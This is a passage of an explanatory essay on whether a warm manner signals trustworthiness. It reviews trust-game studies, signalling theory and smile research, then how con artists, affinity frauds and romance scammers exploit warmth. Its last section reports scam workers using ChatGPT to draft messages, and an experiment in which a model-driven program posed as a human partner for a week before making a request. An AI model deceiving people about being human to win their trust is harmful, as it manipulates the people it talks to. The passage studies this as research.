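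They then combined these four studies with the original experiment and a replication by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt, which had 158 players. The overall odds ratio was 2.19, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied widely, and an estimated 79% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce. Only the study with the largest groups showed no sign of accuracy, and the researchers suggest that its players may have learned less about each person.

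Odds ratios are more useful here than the percentage of correct predictions because, when most people cooperate and most players predict cooperation, many predictions will be right by chance. In Study 1, players who already knew each other made correct predictions 70% of the time, which is below the 74.5% expected by chance.

An odds ratio can be converted to a likelihood ratio by assuming that players are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors. An odds ratio of 2.19 then means that they predict cooperation from about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Someone who first thought that 70% of people would cooperate could raise that estimate to about 78% for a person who seems cooperative. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2 or 1.9.

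In practice, players in these studies predicted cooperation too often. If they predict it for 80% of cooperators, the same odds ratio implies that they also predict it for about 65% of defectors. A prediction of cooperation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the estimated chance of cooperation from 70% to 74%, whereas a prediction of defection lowers it to 57%. As with the strangers at the station, the less common signal changes the estimate more. Sparks and colleagues also found tentative statistical signs that players succeeded more by noticing that someone meant to defect than by recognising signals of cooperation.

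All of these ratios are based on players' overall judgments after 10 to 30 minutes of conversation, which could reflect anything the other person said about the game. The ratio for a smile alone could be quite different.

### When nobody knows a game is coming

Strangers who meet don't usually know that they will soon have to trust each other with money. To test this more ordinary situation, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, put 105 students who had never met into groups of three and had them chat for 10 minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others in their group. They then guessed how the others had played and earned $1 for each correct guess.

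Of the 206 choices, 66% were cooperative. Students correctly guessed how someone had treated them 109 times out of 206, and chance alone would have given 108.1 correct guesses. A student who ignored the conversation and always guessed "cooperate" would have been right about 66% of the time. More than 90% of the students treated both partners the same way, so there was a stable tendency to detect, but the students failed to detect it.

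The researchers also showed videos of the conversations to other people. Seventy viewers who didn't know about the game while watching guessed right 228 times out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance, which was just short of statistical significance. The whole advantage came from viewers judging the opposite sex, a pattern nobody had predicted and that may not hold up. Another 35 viewers, who knew about the game in advance, did no better than chance. The different guessers also didn't agree with each other about who would cooperate, whereas researchers do find agreement when they average ratings of faces.

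The students may have failed because they assumed others would act as they did. About 87% of their guesses about how a partner had treated them matched how they had treated that partner. They guessed after making their own choices, so some may have wanted an explanation that made them look better. A student who had defected, for example, might have preferred to believe that the partner had defected too. The students might have done better if they had guessed first.

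Manson and colleagues also report that students expected *more* cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative tendencies, once the analysis accounted for the students' own choices. They link this to the view that such people can be convincingly charming. The result would matter to anyone who relies on charm as a guide, but it reached significance in only one of four versions of the analysis, so it could easily be a fluke.

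First impressions predicted trustworthiness in studies of announced games, but not after small talk. The positive evidence comes from a handful of mostly small studies of student players, with results that vary widely. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because Sparks and his co-authors included every study they could find and even the lower end of their confidence interval is above 1. That reasoning would be weaker if unsuccessful studies went unpublished.

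Another possibility is that the players really did predict each other's choices, but not by reading character. In the original experiment, people could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Manson and colleagues note that this changes the task from spotting defectors to spotting liars. Conversation can also change what people intend to do. If two players talk themselves into cooperating, each can predict the other correctly just by assuming that they both feel the same way. The combined odds ratio doesn't distinguish this from an ability to see who is trustworthy.

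The signal seems more likely to be small but real than a pure artefact, at least when people have discussed the decision in advance. The traveller's situation is partly like the announced games, because the stranger has made an offer and already knows whether he intends to keep it. But the players had many minutes to listen and ask questions, while the traveller has only a second or two.

### Gestures, and a robot that copied them

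If people do pick up something in live conversation, smiling may be one of the things they notice. According to Manson and colleagues, Reed's team found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than players who showed contempt. It made no difference whether the smile was the kind psychologists usually consider genuine. This is some of the most direct evidence that a warm expression goes with good behaviour, but a comparison with contemptuous players can't show how much of the difference comes from the smile and how much from the contempt.

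DeSteno and his colleagues looked for combinations of gestures instead. In an experiment they published in 2012, 86 students talked in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by instant messaging, without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then received four tokens, each worth $1 if they kept it or $2 to their partner if they gave it away. Students who had talked face to face predicted their partner's generosity more accurately, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Both groups gave away about the same number of tokens.

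The researchers then counted 12 kinds of behaviour in videos of the face-to-face conversations, including smiles, laughs and nods. They settled on a set of four: crossing the arms, leaning away, touching the face and touching the hands. None predicted much alone, but students who did more of the four overall gave fewer tokens. Smiling, which the students did about 19 times each in five minutes, was not in the set. The researchers chose the four partly from the same data they used to test them, and acknowledged that the result might be a coincidence.

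In a second experiment, they used Nexi, a humanoid robot with a moving face, arms and hands. Two people in another room controlled it, one speaking for it and the other moving its body. The robot talked for 10 minutes with each of 64 participants, who didn't know about the operators. With about half of them, chosen at random, it made the four suspicious gestures in place of some ordinary ones. The gestures lowered participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness but not how much they liked it. Participants who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

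Using a robot let the researchers control every movement, which is hard with a human actor. They took the result as confirmation that their four gestures are a valid signal. It confirms that the gestures make observers suspicious, but not that people who make them are less trustworthy. Testing that requires comparing people's gestures with what they do with their money. Manson and colleagues did this for the same four gestures, using coding instructions from DeSteno. Among the 90 of their 105 students with usable counts, those who made the gestures more often were no more likely to defect.

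In the robot experiment, an animator designed Nexi's movements and the researchers assigned them at random, so the movements gave no information about how generous Nexi would be. Participants still treated them as evidence of its generosity.

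## Why does warmth carry information about intent among people?

A warm manner is evidence of good intentions only if something makes it more common among people who mean well. It isn't enough that the manner and the intentions belong to the same person, since a thief can smile too. Nothing connected the robot Nexi's gestures with its generosity, but in people there may be several connections. People who don't care may find warmth tiring to keep up, or friendly people may have relationships to lose if they betray someone. The feelings that lead people to help may also show in their faces and voices.

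### Displays that are expensive to fake

Employers can't see ability when they hire, or even soon afterwards, so they rely on what the economist Michael Spence calls imperfect indicators in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981). His earlier paper *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a degree can help employers find able workers even if the course taught nothing useful. Less able people find studying harder. If the extra pay for graduates makes the effort worthwhile for able people but not for others, only able people will get degrees.

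The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals in 1975. A peacock's huge tail is a burden that a weak bird could hardly bear, so a peahen can use it to judge his strength. Both theories require the signal to be a greater burden for those who lack the hidden quality than for those who have it, as Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues (2011) explain in *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities*.

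The same reasoning applies to warmth. Suppose that a woman in trouble wants someone to listen to her for a whole evening. The evening costs 4 units of effort and boredom for a person who cares about her, and 15 for a person who doesn't. Her trust afterwards is worth 10 to either of them. The caring person gains 6 by listening and the uncaring person would lose 5, so only the caring person listens, and she can safely trust whoever stays. Other costs give other results:

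| Cost if caring | Cost if uncaring | Net gain if caring | Net gain if uncaring | Who listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 6 | −5 | Only the caring |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | −5 | Only the caring |
| 12 | 15 | −2 | −5 | Nobody |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Everybody |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Everybody |

Listening separates caring people from uncaring people only when the benefit is greater than the cost to the caring and less than the cost to the uncaring. In the second row, listening costs a caring friend nothing, perhaps because she enjoys the company, but it is still informative. The name "costly signal" is therefore a little misleading, because what matters is the cost to people who would fake caring.

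In the last row, both costs have fallen to 1 and everybody listens. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the woman learns nothing about who cares. People may still feel they have to listen, because anyone who didn't would look cold. Birthday greetings have become somewhat like this. Remembering a friend's birthday used to take some thought, but now a phone gives the reminder and software can write the message. A smile and a "good morning" have always been about this easy.

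In practice, some uncaring people will stay and listen, and some caring people won't. If the burden of the evening is below 10 for 90% of caring people and 30% of uncaring people, caring people are three times as likely to stay. Someone who initially thought that 70% of people care would then put the chance that a person who stayed and listened cares at about 88%.

Being trusted may also be worth more to a cheat than to an honest person. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes an experiment with this feature. A player first divides £8 with someone else, keeping either £7 or, if he is generous, £4.50. In a trust game, the same player gets £2 if the other player doesn't trust him, £6 if she trusts him and he returns some of the money, and £10 if she trusts him and he keeps it all. The generous split costs him £2.50, while her trust is worth £4 to him if he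 is honest and £8 if he is not. A player who knows that generosity will win her trust therefore has more to gain from it, at least in money, if he plans to cheat. So generosity is better evidence when the generous person doesn't expect anything to depend on it.

*Cooperating to show that you care* models a case in which help does work as a signal. One person can make a sacrifice to help another, who then decides whether to trust the first. In the model's honest outcome, people who help always honor that trust, and people who don't help would have betrayed it. Helping is a smaller sacrifice overall for someone with a stake in the other person's welfare, because the helper then shares in the benefit. The stranger at the station doesn't fit this model well, because carrying a suitcase upstairs is about as tiring for a thief as for a real helper, and the thief also expects to keep the suitcase.

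### When talk is free

Saying "I only want to help" is *cheap talk*, meaning the speaker loses nothing by saying it and isn't bound by it. The woman in the example can't use it to tell who cares, because an uncaring person would also gain 10 by being believed and would say the same words.

Cheap talk is still informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. If two friends are trying to meet and one says she is at the north entrance, the other can believe her, because she would gain nothing by lying. Often their interests overlap only in part, and the listener has more reason to believe some claims than others. A shoe seller may exaggerate how long a pair will last, but has little reason to mislead a customer about whether it runs small, since the customer would return shoes that didn't fit. Friendly words are informative in the same way between people who already share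 an aim, such as two neighbours clearing snow from a shared path. The traveller can't rely on them, because a kind stranger and a thief both want their offer to be accepted.

In practice, cheap talk has more influence than this reasoning suggests. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites experiments in which cheap talk and emotions helped strangers trust each other in one-off games. One explanation is that some people dislike lying even when they would gain from it. Another, which the paper discusses, is that humans have always had some chance of meeting again, so natural selection may have favoured people who cooperate even when a meeting looks like the last.

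### What a cheat stands to lose

The chance of meeting again can make it profitable to keep faith, even for someone who cares only about their own gain. Suppose that two people deal with each other repeatedly, that each round of honest dealing is worth 10 to one of them, and that he could gain 50 once by cheating. After that, his partner would never deal with him again. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The next round happens with probability *d*, the one after that with probability *d*², and so on. These add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), the average number of rounds still to come. Keeping faith therefore pays when

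gain from betrayal < *d*/(1 − *d*) × value of each later round

If *d* is 0.9, he can expect nine more rounds, worth 90 in all. That is more than the 50 he would gain by cheating, so he doesn't cheat. If *d* is 0.5, he can expect only one more round, worth 10, so he cheats. He breaks even when *d* is about 0.83, which gives him five more expected rounds. His choice depends on how many rounds he expects, even if he is equally kind or unkind in all of these cases.

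The calculation assumes that the partner will find out. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected loss at a *d* of 0.9 falls from 90 to 45, and cheating is profitable again. Gossip raises the expected loss, because a cheat may lose the business of everyone who hears about it. A porter who works at the station every day, with a name badge and a supervisor, has much more to lose by walking off with a suitcase than a stranger passing through, who has almost nothing to lose unless someone catches him.

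All this gives people a reason to keep faith, but it doesn't explain why their manner would help anyone predict whether they will. One possible link is that people put more effort into relationships they expect to last. A shopkeeper who learns her regular customers' names and asks after their children benefits from that effort for years, while someone selling umbrellas to tourists wouldn't. Her warmth is therefore evidence that she expects to see her customers again and would lose by cheating them. This evidence is far from conclusive, since a swindler who expects to make 50 from a single sale could also find it worthwhile to learn a name.

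A record of past behaviour is more direct evidence, and people seem to use it when they have it. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* describes how people start with a general level of trust in strangers, then replace it with trust based on what they learn about a particular partner. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) found in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* that participants who saw only faces sent 42% more money to trustworthy-looking partners. When participants also knew something about how the partners had behaved before, the difference was only 6%.

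### Helping without counting the cost

A partner who cooperates only because it benefits him will stop when it no longer does. Suppose that the future of a relationship is worth 90, as above, and that the temptation to cheat is usually 50 but rises to 200 in one round out of ten. A partner who checks the temptation each time will cheat when it is 200. If he never checks, he faces an average temptation of 65, which is less than 90, so he benefits from always cooperating. He is also a safer partner, because he won't cheat even when the temptation is 200. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) analyses this kind of cooperation, in which people help without first finding out how much they would have to give up.

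Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments to test whether people signal that they are trustworthy by cooperating without calculating the cost. In one, participants could choose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants calculated less when they knew that others would see how they had decided. Those who cooperated without calculating seemed more trustworthy to observers and were more trustworthy in a later game. Simple theories of reciprocity don't predict this, because they imply that people should always weigh the costs against the benefits before they cooperate.

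Later evidence is mixed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one result from each of 26 papers and succeeded with 14. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, although the new sample had 1,826 people and the original had 735. The replicators warn that a failure to replicate one result doesn't necessarily apply to the others in the same paper. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that helping without checking the personal cost is a signal of trustworthiness, but they found only mixed evidence that observers trust such helpers more.

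The idea is still useful for thinking about warmth, since people often value a friend who readily agrees to help move a sofa before asking how heavy it is. But the participants who calculated less when others were watching had apparently noticed that helping without calculating looks good, so people can also do it for show.

### Feelings as guarantees

A person who feels bad about betraying others may stay loyal even to people he will never see again. The economist Robert Frank set out this idea in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. Jack Hirshleifer had made a related argument in a 1987 essay on how emotions can guarantee threats and promises.

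Suppose again that a man could gain 50 by cheating, this time with no chance of another meeting. If he cares only about money, he will cheat, so you can't rely on his promise not to. But if guilt would hurt him as much as losing 60, cheating would leave him 10 worse off, so you can rely on him even when nobody would find out.

On its own, guilt is a handicap, because he passes up 50 whenever he could have got away with taking it. It benefits him only if other people can see that he is prone to guilt and choose him for dealings that depend on trust. His advantage also lasts only as long as people without guilt can't show the same signs. If they could, partners would choose them just as often, and they would take the 50 as well. Anger can make threats believable in a similar way, because an angry person may take revenge even when doing so leaves them worse off.

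Brown, Palameta and Moore (2003), in *Are there nonverbal cues to commitment*, say the central assumption of both models is that others can reliably detect these emotions. If so, emotional expressions would be an extreme kind of costly signal, because people without the feeling could hardly produce them. Darwin had this idea before economists did, writing in 1872 that slyness shows mainly in movements around the eyes because the will has less control over them than over the movements of the body.

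Such signs don't seem to be obvious in ordinary conversation. Manson and colleagues found that students couldn't pick out the defectors they had chatted with. The signs may be faint, or the students may have had little reason to look for them before they knew about the game.

### Does empathy lead to costly help?

The emotional account also requires that feelings influence behaviour when helping requires a sacrifice. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in experiments first published in 1981. In the best-known design, participants watched a young woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear. They could offer to take her place. If they refused, some participants could leave soon, while others would have to keep watching.

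Someone who only wants to stop feeling uncomfortable can leave. In an experiment where participants could offer to take electric shocks in a woman's place, most of those who felt little empathy for her did not offer when it was easy to leave. The researchers led other participants to feel more empathy, for instance by describing the woman as similar to them, and most of these participants offered to take the shocks even though they could have left. Robert Cialdini and others have disputed whether the motive was unselfish, because empathy also makes people sad and helping may relieve the sadness. The helper's motive matters less to the person in need than whether they get help.

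These experiments link empathy to helping, but not to a warm manner. They didn't test whether an onlooker could tell what participants felt from their faces or voices. A shy person may feel a lot of empathy without showing much of it.

### Do kind people look different?

Brown and colleagues tested whether helpful people show it in their faces and voices. They gave students a questionnaire about how often they had helped others and selected the top and bottom 10%, whom they called altruists and non-altruists. In a separate group of students, high scorers gave strangers an average of 24.5 out of 40 lottery tickets and low scorers gave 17.3, so the questionnaire does reflect actual generosity.

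In the first experiment, four altruists and four non-altruists retold the story of Little Red Riding Hood on camera, so they all said roughly the same thing. Another 106 students watched them in pairs and judged which person in each pair was more helpful. They were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and only 7 of them got all four pairs right. Viewers tended to choose the people other raters had judged more expressive and better at playing a role. They may therefore have been responding to liveliness, and with only eight people on film, one or two lively altruists could account for the whole result.

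In the second experiment, five altruists and five non-altruists gave a partner instructions in a board game, sometimes to win points for themselves and sometimes for the partner. Viewers, who didn't know who would get the points, rated how concerned and attentive each person looked on an 89-millimetre scale. When the points went to the partner, altruists looked slightly more concerned than non-altruists (52.0 against 49.5). When the points went to the person giving instructions, non-altruists looked much more concerned than altruists (55.8 against 47.3). So a concerned look may show that someone cares about the outcome without showing whom they want to benefit.

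The third experiment examined the expressions themselves, including the *Duchenne smile*, in which the muscle around the eyes tightens as well as the one that lifts the corners of the mouth. Many psychologists have treated it as the mark of a genuine smile. *The Duchenne smile (1990)* reports an experiment in which people watched films alone. Their Duchenne smiles occurred more often during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and correlated with the enjoyment they reported, while their other smiles did not.

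Brown's team filmed ten altruists and ten non-altruists introducing themselves, and observers coded their expressions with the sound off:

| Expression | Correlation with being an altruist |
|---|---|
| More symmetrical smiles | 0.72 |
| More head nods | 0.51 |
| Shorter smiles | 0.44 |
| More activity in the eye muscle | 0.30 |
| More furrowing of the brow in concern | 0.26 |
| More open smiles | 0.14 |
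| More eyebrow raises | 0.12 |

The researchers report the first five as statistically significant and conclude that expressions outside voluntary control distinguish altruists, as Frank predicted. But with only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to pass the usual significance test. The eye muscle and the furrowed brow fall short of that, and the length of the smiles is borderline. The two clearest results are symmetry, which fits Frank's theory, and nodding, which doesn't, because anyone can nod on purpose. The number of open smiles hardly differed, so how much someone smiled would have been little help in identifying altruists.

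Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their altruists might simply be better at boasting about past good deeds. They also compared people who scored at the two extremes of the questionnaire, so the differences between more typical people are probably smaller.

### Smiles in a trust game

Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues (2015), in *Honest signaling in trust interactions*, compared people's smiles with what they then did with money. In Toulouse, 84 people each recorded two clips of about 15 seconds, trying to persuade a stranger to trust them. The researchers didn't mention smiling. In Lyon, 198 people watched the clips, decided whether to send money, and rated how genuine the smiles looked. The researchers tripled any money sent, and the people in the clips could keep all of it, two-thirds or half.

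Viewers were more willing to send money when a smile looked more genuine, and this tended to benefit them. An increase of one standard deviation in how genuine the smile looked was associated with an expected gain of about $1.30 over the two trials. The 2011 draft of the paper tried to establish what the smiles signaled. Some people in the videos played for 8 euros and others for 4, and viewers rated the smiles of the 8-euro group as more genuine by about a third of a standard deviation. Half of a larger pot is more money, so part of the advantage of trusting this group may have had nothing to do with their character. Fewer people in the 8-euro group returned any money.

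The evidence about character is weaker. In a simple comparison, people with more genuine-looking smiles were more likely to return something. But in a regression, a genuine smile was not a statistically significant predictor of an unselfish choice. According to the draft's abstract, less honest people find it harder to smile convincingly, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

The researchers take the effect of the stakes as evidence that a convincing smile requires effort, which people are more willing to make for a larger reward. But this also suggests that people have some control over how genuine they look. A person who plans to keep everything gains the most from a larger pot, so he has at least as much reason to make the effort as someone who plans to share.

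The viewers could also have paid more attention to the base rate. After the first clip, 55% of the people in the videos chose to return half of the tripled money, 31% returned the original stake and 14% returned nothing. The average return was about 1.14 times the stake, so on those figures a viewer who trusted everyone would have made a small profit, but viewers trusted only 37% of the people in the videos. In Zurich, where Jaeger's team ran a similar game, the best policy was to trust nobody, so a base rate from one group can be badly wrong for another.

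### Smiling on purpose

The emotional account is in doubt if people can produce a Duchenne smile at will. According to the British Psychological Society, Sarah Gunnery, Judith Hall and Mollie Ruben found in 2012 that some people can. In part of their study, participants acted out social situations, and some used the eye muscle that marks a Duchenne smile without being told to. The result may underestimate how many people can do this, because the participants, unlike a con artist, had nothing to gain from a convincing performance.

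In a later study, Gunnery and Hall found that people with this ability were more persuasive when they tried to get someone to drink a juice. When the juice tasted pleasant, their advantage came partly from using the smile. When it tasted unpleasant, they were still more persuasive, but the smile didn't explain why. They may have had a broader skill at controlling the impression they make.

The Duchenne smile is still some evidence of enjoyment, because people produce it more often when they are enjoying themselves than when they are not. But someone can enjoy themselves without having goodwill towards others. Observers may learn more about personality from smiles. Witkower, Tian and colleagues, in *Smile variation leaks personality and increases the accuracy of interpersonal judgments*, argue that small differences in how people smile help others judge what they are like. Brown and colleagues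 note that the traits people judge accurately from nonverbal behaviour are sociability and extraversion, which are a poor guide to honesty.

The psychologist Alan Fridlund sees facial expressions as social tools that people use to influence what others do next, and he rejects the idea that they are mainly signs of emotion that leak out. In an experiment he published in 1991, people watched a pleasant film either with a friend or alone, and some of those who were alone believed that a friend was watching the same film elsewhere. People smiled more if they were with a friend or believed a friend was also watching, but they didn't report feeling happier.

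If Fridlund is right, a smile can still be informative, but more as an offer to be friendly. Observers could rely on it when both sides want the same thing or when the person smiling would later suffer for going back on it. The porter's smile would then be more reliable than the passing stranger's, even if the two men felt the same.

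## How do con artists exploit trust in warm people?

Con artists mean harm but have every reason to seem kind, which makes fraud a hard case for judging intentions by warmth. Warmth is some evidence of good intentions when it is hard to fake, when cheats have a reputation to lose, or when people have had time to see how someone behaves. Con artists look for situations without these safeguards, or find ways to fake them.

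### Why there are always some fakes

Faking warmth works because most warm people are honest, which gives others reason to trust them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person gains 10 points by trusting an honest stranger and loses 40 by trusting a cheat. If 5% of warm strangers are cheats, someone who trusts them all gains 7.5 points per stranger on average. People therefore keep trusting, cheating keeps working, and more people take it up. Once cheats reach 20%, the average gain falls to zero, so people become wary and some cheats give up. The share of cheats should settle near 20%, although people can't see the true figure and may go on trusting well past that point.

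Punishment can keep the share of cheats lower. If a cheat takes 40 from each victim, and one victim in ten catches him and makes him pay 500, his expected penalty is 50 per victim, so he loses money by cheating even if everybody trusts him.

A warm manner can count slightly against someone. Springer, who has classified Ponzi schemes (a kind of investment fraud), notes that people often describe the operators as "friendly and charismatic". A cold operator would find few investors. Suppose that 70% of sellers are honest and the rest are con artists, and that 80% of the honest sellers and all of the con artists act warmly. A seller's warmth then lowers the probability that he is honest from 70% to 65%. So warmth may be a useful sign of good intentions among neighbours but not among people offering investments.

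### Affinity fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Alert* on *affinity fraud* defines it as an investment scam that preys on an identifiable group, such as a religious or ethnic community or the elderly. The fraudster often belongs to the group or pretends to. Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from new ones, so a worthless investment seems profitable. The scheme collapses when new money runs out and investors ask for theirs back.

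In one case, the SEC obtained an emergency court order to stop a $7.5 million Ponzi scheme in the Persian-Jewish community of Los Angeles. According to its complaint, the promoter belonged to the community. He raised money from 11 investors by promising huge returns on shares in well-known companies that had not yet gone public, and spent nearly $1.6 million of it on jewellery, expensive cars and VIP tickets to sporting events.

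A con artist who resembles the people being targeted starts with an advantage, since people tend to see warmth in those who are like them. The SEC's *Avoiding Investment Fraud in Your Faith-Based Community* (2019) warns that people may be especially inclined to trust someone who seems to share their beliefs and values.

Affinity fraud exploits the trust within a close community, even though gossip travels fast there and should make cheating risky. Fraudsters often recruit respected leaders, who may sincerely believe in the investment and lose their own money in it. A leader's concern for his reputation doesn't protect the other members if the fraudster has fooled him too. Early payouts give the scheme a false record of honest dealing. When it fails, victims often try to settle the matter within the group instead of going to the authorities, so the fraudster faces less risk than an outsider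 would expect.

Bernard Madoff ran the most famous Ponzi scheme, in which victims invested more than $8 billion. Authorities arrested him in December 2008, after he told his family that his investment business was a lie. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison partly because of a letter about an 86-year-old widow. Madoff had put his arm around her and kindly told her not to worry, because her money was safe with him. The gesture was easy to make, and she had no way to see his accounts.

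Deason and his co-authors studied 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012 to find out how typical such cases are. The victims included the perpetrator's family or friends in 11% of the schemes. The perpetrator shared a religion with the victims in 10% and an ethnic background in 7%. These ties were therefore present in at most 28% of the schemes, and in fewer if some schemes involved more than one. The researchers also give a figure of 46%, but it includes schemes aimed at elderly people, who may have had no tie to the fraudster.

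These figures come from court filings and press releases, which may leave out some personal ties. They also lack a comparison with honest investments, which spread through friends and congregations too, so the 28% can't show whether an offer from a fellow churchgoer is riskier than one from a stranger.

Ponzi schemes in which victims had a tie to the fraudster (affinity schemes) lasted longer, while those that recruited investors through mass media ended sooner. The researchers suggest that victims with such a tie keep trusting the fraudster for longer, though they may also be slower to report him. The researchers also state in the abstract that affinity schemes tend to raise more money or leave more for the perpetrator, but their regressions support only the finding about duration. The link between Ponzi schemes and states where people trust strangers more is also statistically weak (p =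 0.13, above the usual cut-off of 0.05).

Personal ties can spread a fraud quickly even if most investors tell few people about it. Rantala (2016) studied a large Ponzi scheme that people could join only if a member invited them. Most members brought in few people, but a small number brought in a great many. Each new member knew someone already in the scheme, though that person might know no more about the investment than the new member did.

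### Love bombing

The term *love bombing* comes from the Unification Church, a new religious movement whose members used it in the 1970s for showering newcomers with attention, flattery and affection. A recruiter who believed in the movement may have meant every kind word, so this is a less clear case of fakery than a Ponzi scheme. But newcomers could still mistake a welcome the group gave every recruit for personal affection.

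People now use the term "love bombing" mostly for romantic relationships. Cleveland Clinic lists its signs as excessive praise, constant declarations of feeling, unwanted gifts and intense early talk about a shared future. It also says people can love bomb unintentionally. An insecure person who sends forty messages a day may be sincere, but the recipient can't easily tell that person from a manipulator.

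The attention in love bombing seems sincere because it takes so much effort. But it comes very early, before the recipient has seen how the other person behaves when bored, busy or angry. Getting to know someone over time is a safeguard, and love bombing weakens it by making a new relationship feel like an old one.

Little research exists on love bombing. Strutzenberg, Wiersma-Mosley and colleagues (2017) say in *Love-bombing* that theirs is the first empirical study. The study, published in a student journal, surveyed 484 students, 86% of them women, about their own behaviour in relationships. The students rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements that the researchers wrote, based partly on internet blogs. Students who scored higher on these statements tended to have lower self-esteem and to score higher on a narcissism questionnaire.

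The study's method can't support its conclusion that love bombing is common among young adults. It counted anyone who scored above the average of 22.26 as a "love-bomber", which almost guaranteed a share close to the 48% it reported. A student who gave a neutral answer to every statement would have scored 24, so the label includes some people who, on balance, slightly disagreed with the statements. High scores were correlated with insecure attachment (difficulty relying on other people) and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, with secure attachment. The researchers collected no data from the people on the receiving end, so the study can't show whether anyone exploited or harmed them.

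### Romance fraud

In romance fraud, a criminal builds a relationship with someone online to take their money. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. She divided the fraud into seven stages, though not every victim goes through them all.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Motivation | The victim hopes to find an ideal partner |
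| 2. Profile | The criminal's false profile seems to match that hope |
| 3. Grooming | Frequent, intimate conversation builds trust |
| 4. Sting | The criminal asks for money |
| 5. Continuation | Further requests follow |
| 6. Sexual abuse | In a few cases, the criminal exploits the victim sexually once the money is gone |
| 7. Re-victimisation | The victim falls for the same fraud again, or for a new one |

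Whitty regards grooming as the stage that determines whether someone will lose money. Victims told the criminal secrets they had never told anyone else, and talking every day became part of their routine. One woman talked with the man she believed in for two hours every night and noted that many couples who live together talk less. According to a SCARS Institute summary of related interviews, the criminals' "unconditional positive regard" also drew victims in. Many victims looked for evidence, but the criminals sent them forged documents.

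Reputation doesn't protect the victim, because the criminal uses stolen photographs and claims to live abroad. The victim has no mutual friends to ask, and if the scam is exposed, only the invented person's reputation suffers.

The effort of listening doesn't deter a con artist because he stands to gain so much. In the earlier example of the woman in trouble, an evening of listening was a burden of 15 to an uncaring person, and her trust was worth only 10 to him, so he left. If he thought he could take 1,000 from her, he would stay for many evenings.

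A long wait before a request for money can also mislead people. One man Whitty interviewed had broken off with a correspondent who asked for money after two weeks. During the interview it became clear that a second correspondent was also defrauding him. He had believed in that one because they waited more than a year to ask. Waiting a year is usually good evidence of sincerity, since most cheats wouldn't bother, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who can run several such relationships at once.

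Whitty's interviews can't show how to recognise romance fraud early, because she had no comparison group of people in honest online relationships. Honest couples who live far apart also talk every night and tell each other secrets.

In the latest official US figures, for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses at $929 million from confidence and romance fraud and $8.6 billion from investment fraud. The second figure probably includes some frauds that began as a romance and ended in a fake investment. Both figures leave out victims who never reported the fraud, perhaps because they were ashamed or still believed in the relationship.

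Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* dates the same annual report to 6 April 2026. The report was the first to include a section on artificial intelligence, and it counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. According to Security Point Break (2026), confidence and romance scams accounted for just over $19 million of that, or about 2% of all losses from such scams. The true share is probably higher, since victims can mention AI only if they know or suspect that the criminal used it.

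### Language models in romance scams

Criminals use language models in romance fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. These operations specialise in *romance-baiting*, in which they befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Most interviewees were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job.

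In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built up their trust. Workers followed scripts, and managers punished those who missed their quotas. Once a target trusted the worker, senior staff took over and extracted the money. The affectionate messages might therefore have come from someone who wished the target no harm, even though the senior staff who may have written none of them did. People who rely on the warmth heuristic assume that whoever is being kind also decides what happens next, which was untrue here even before the operations began to use AI.

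From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it mainly to improve their wording, translate messages and draft replies. None of the interviewees described a scam that ran without human workers. They said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to do the whole job. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall. Punishment is unlikely to hold the operations back. The paper cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught.

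Gressel's team then tested whether a language model could build trust as well as a person. Participants had platonic text conversations with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were human, but one was a program that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a request to invest. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

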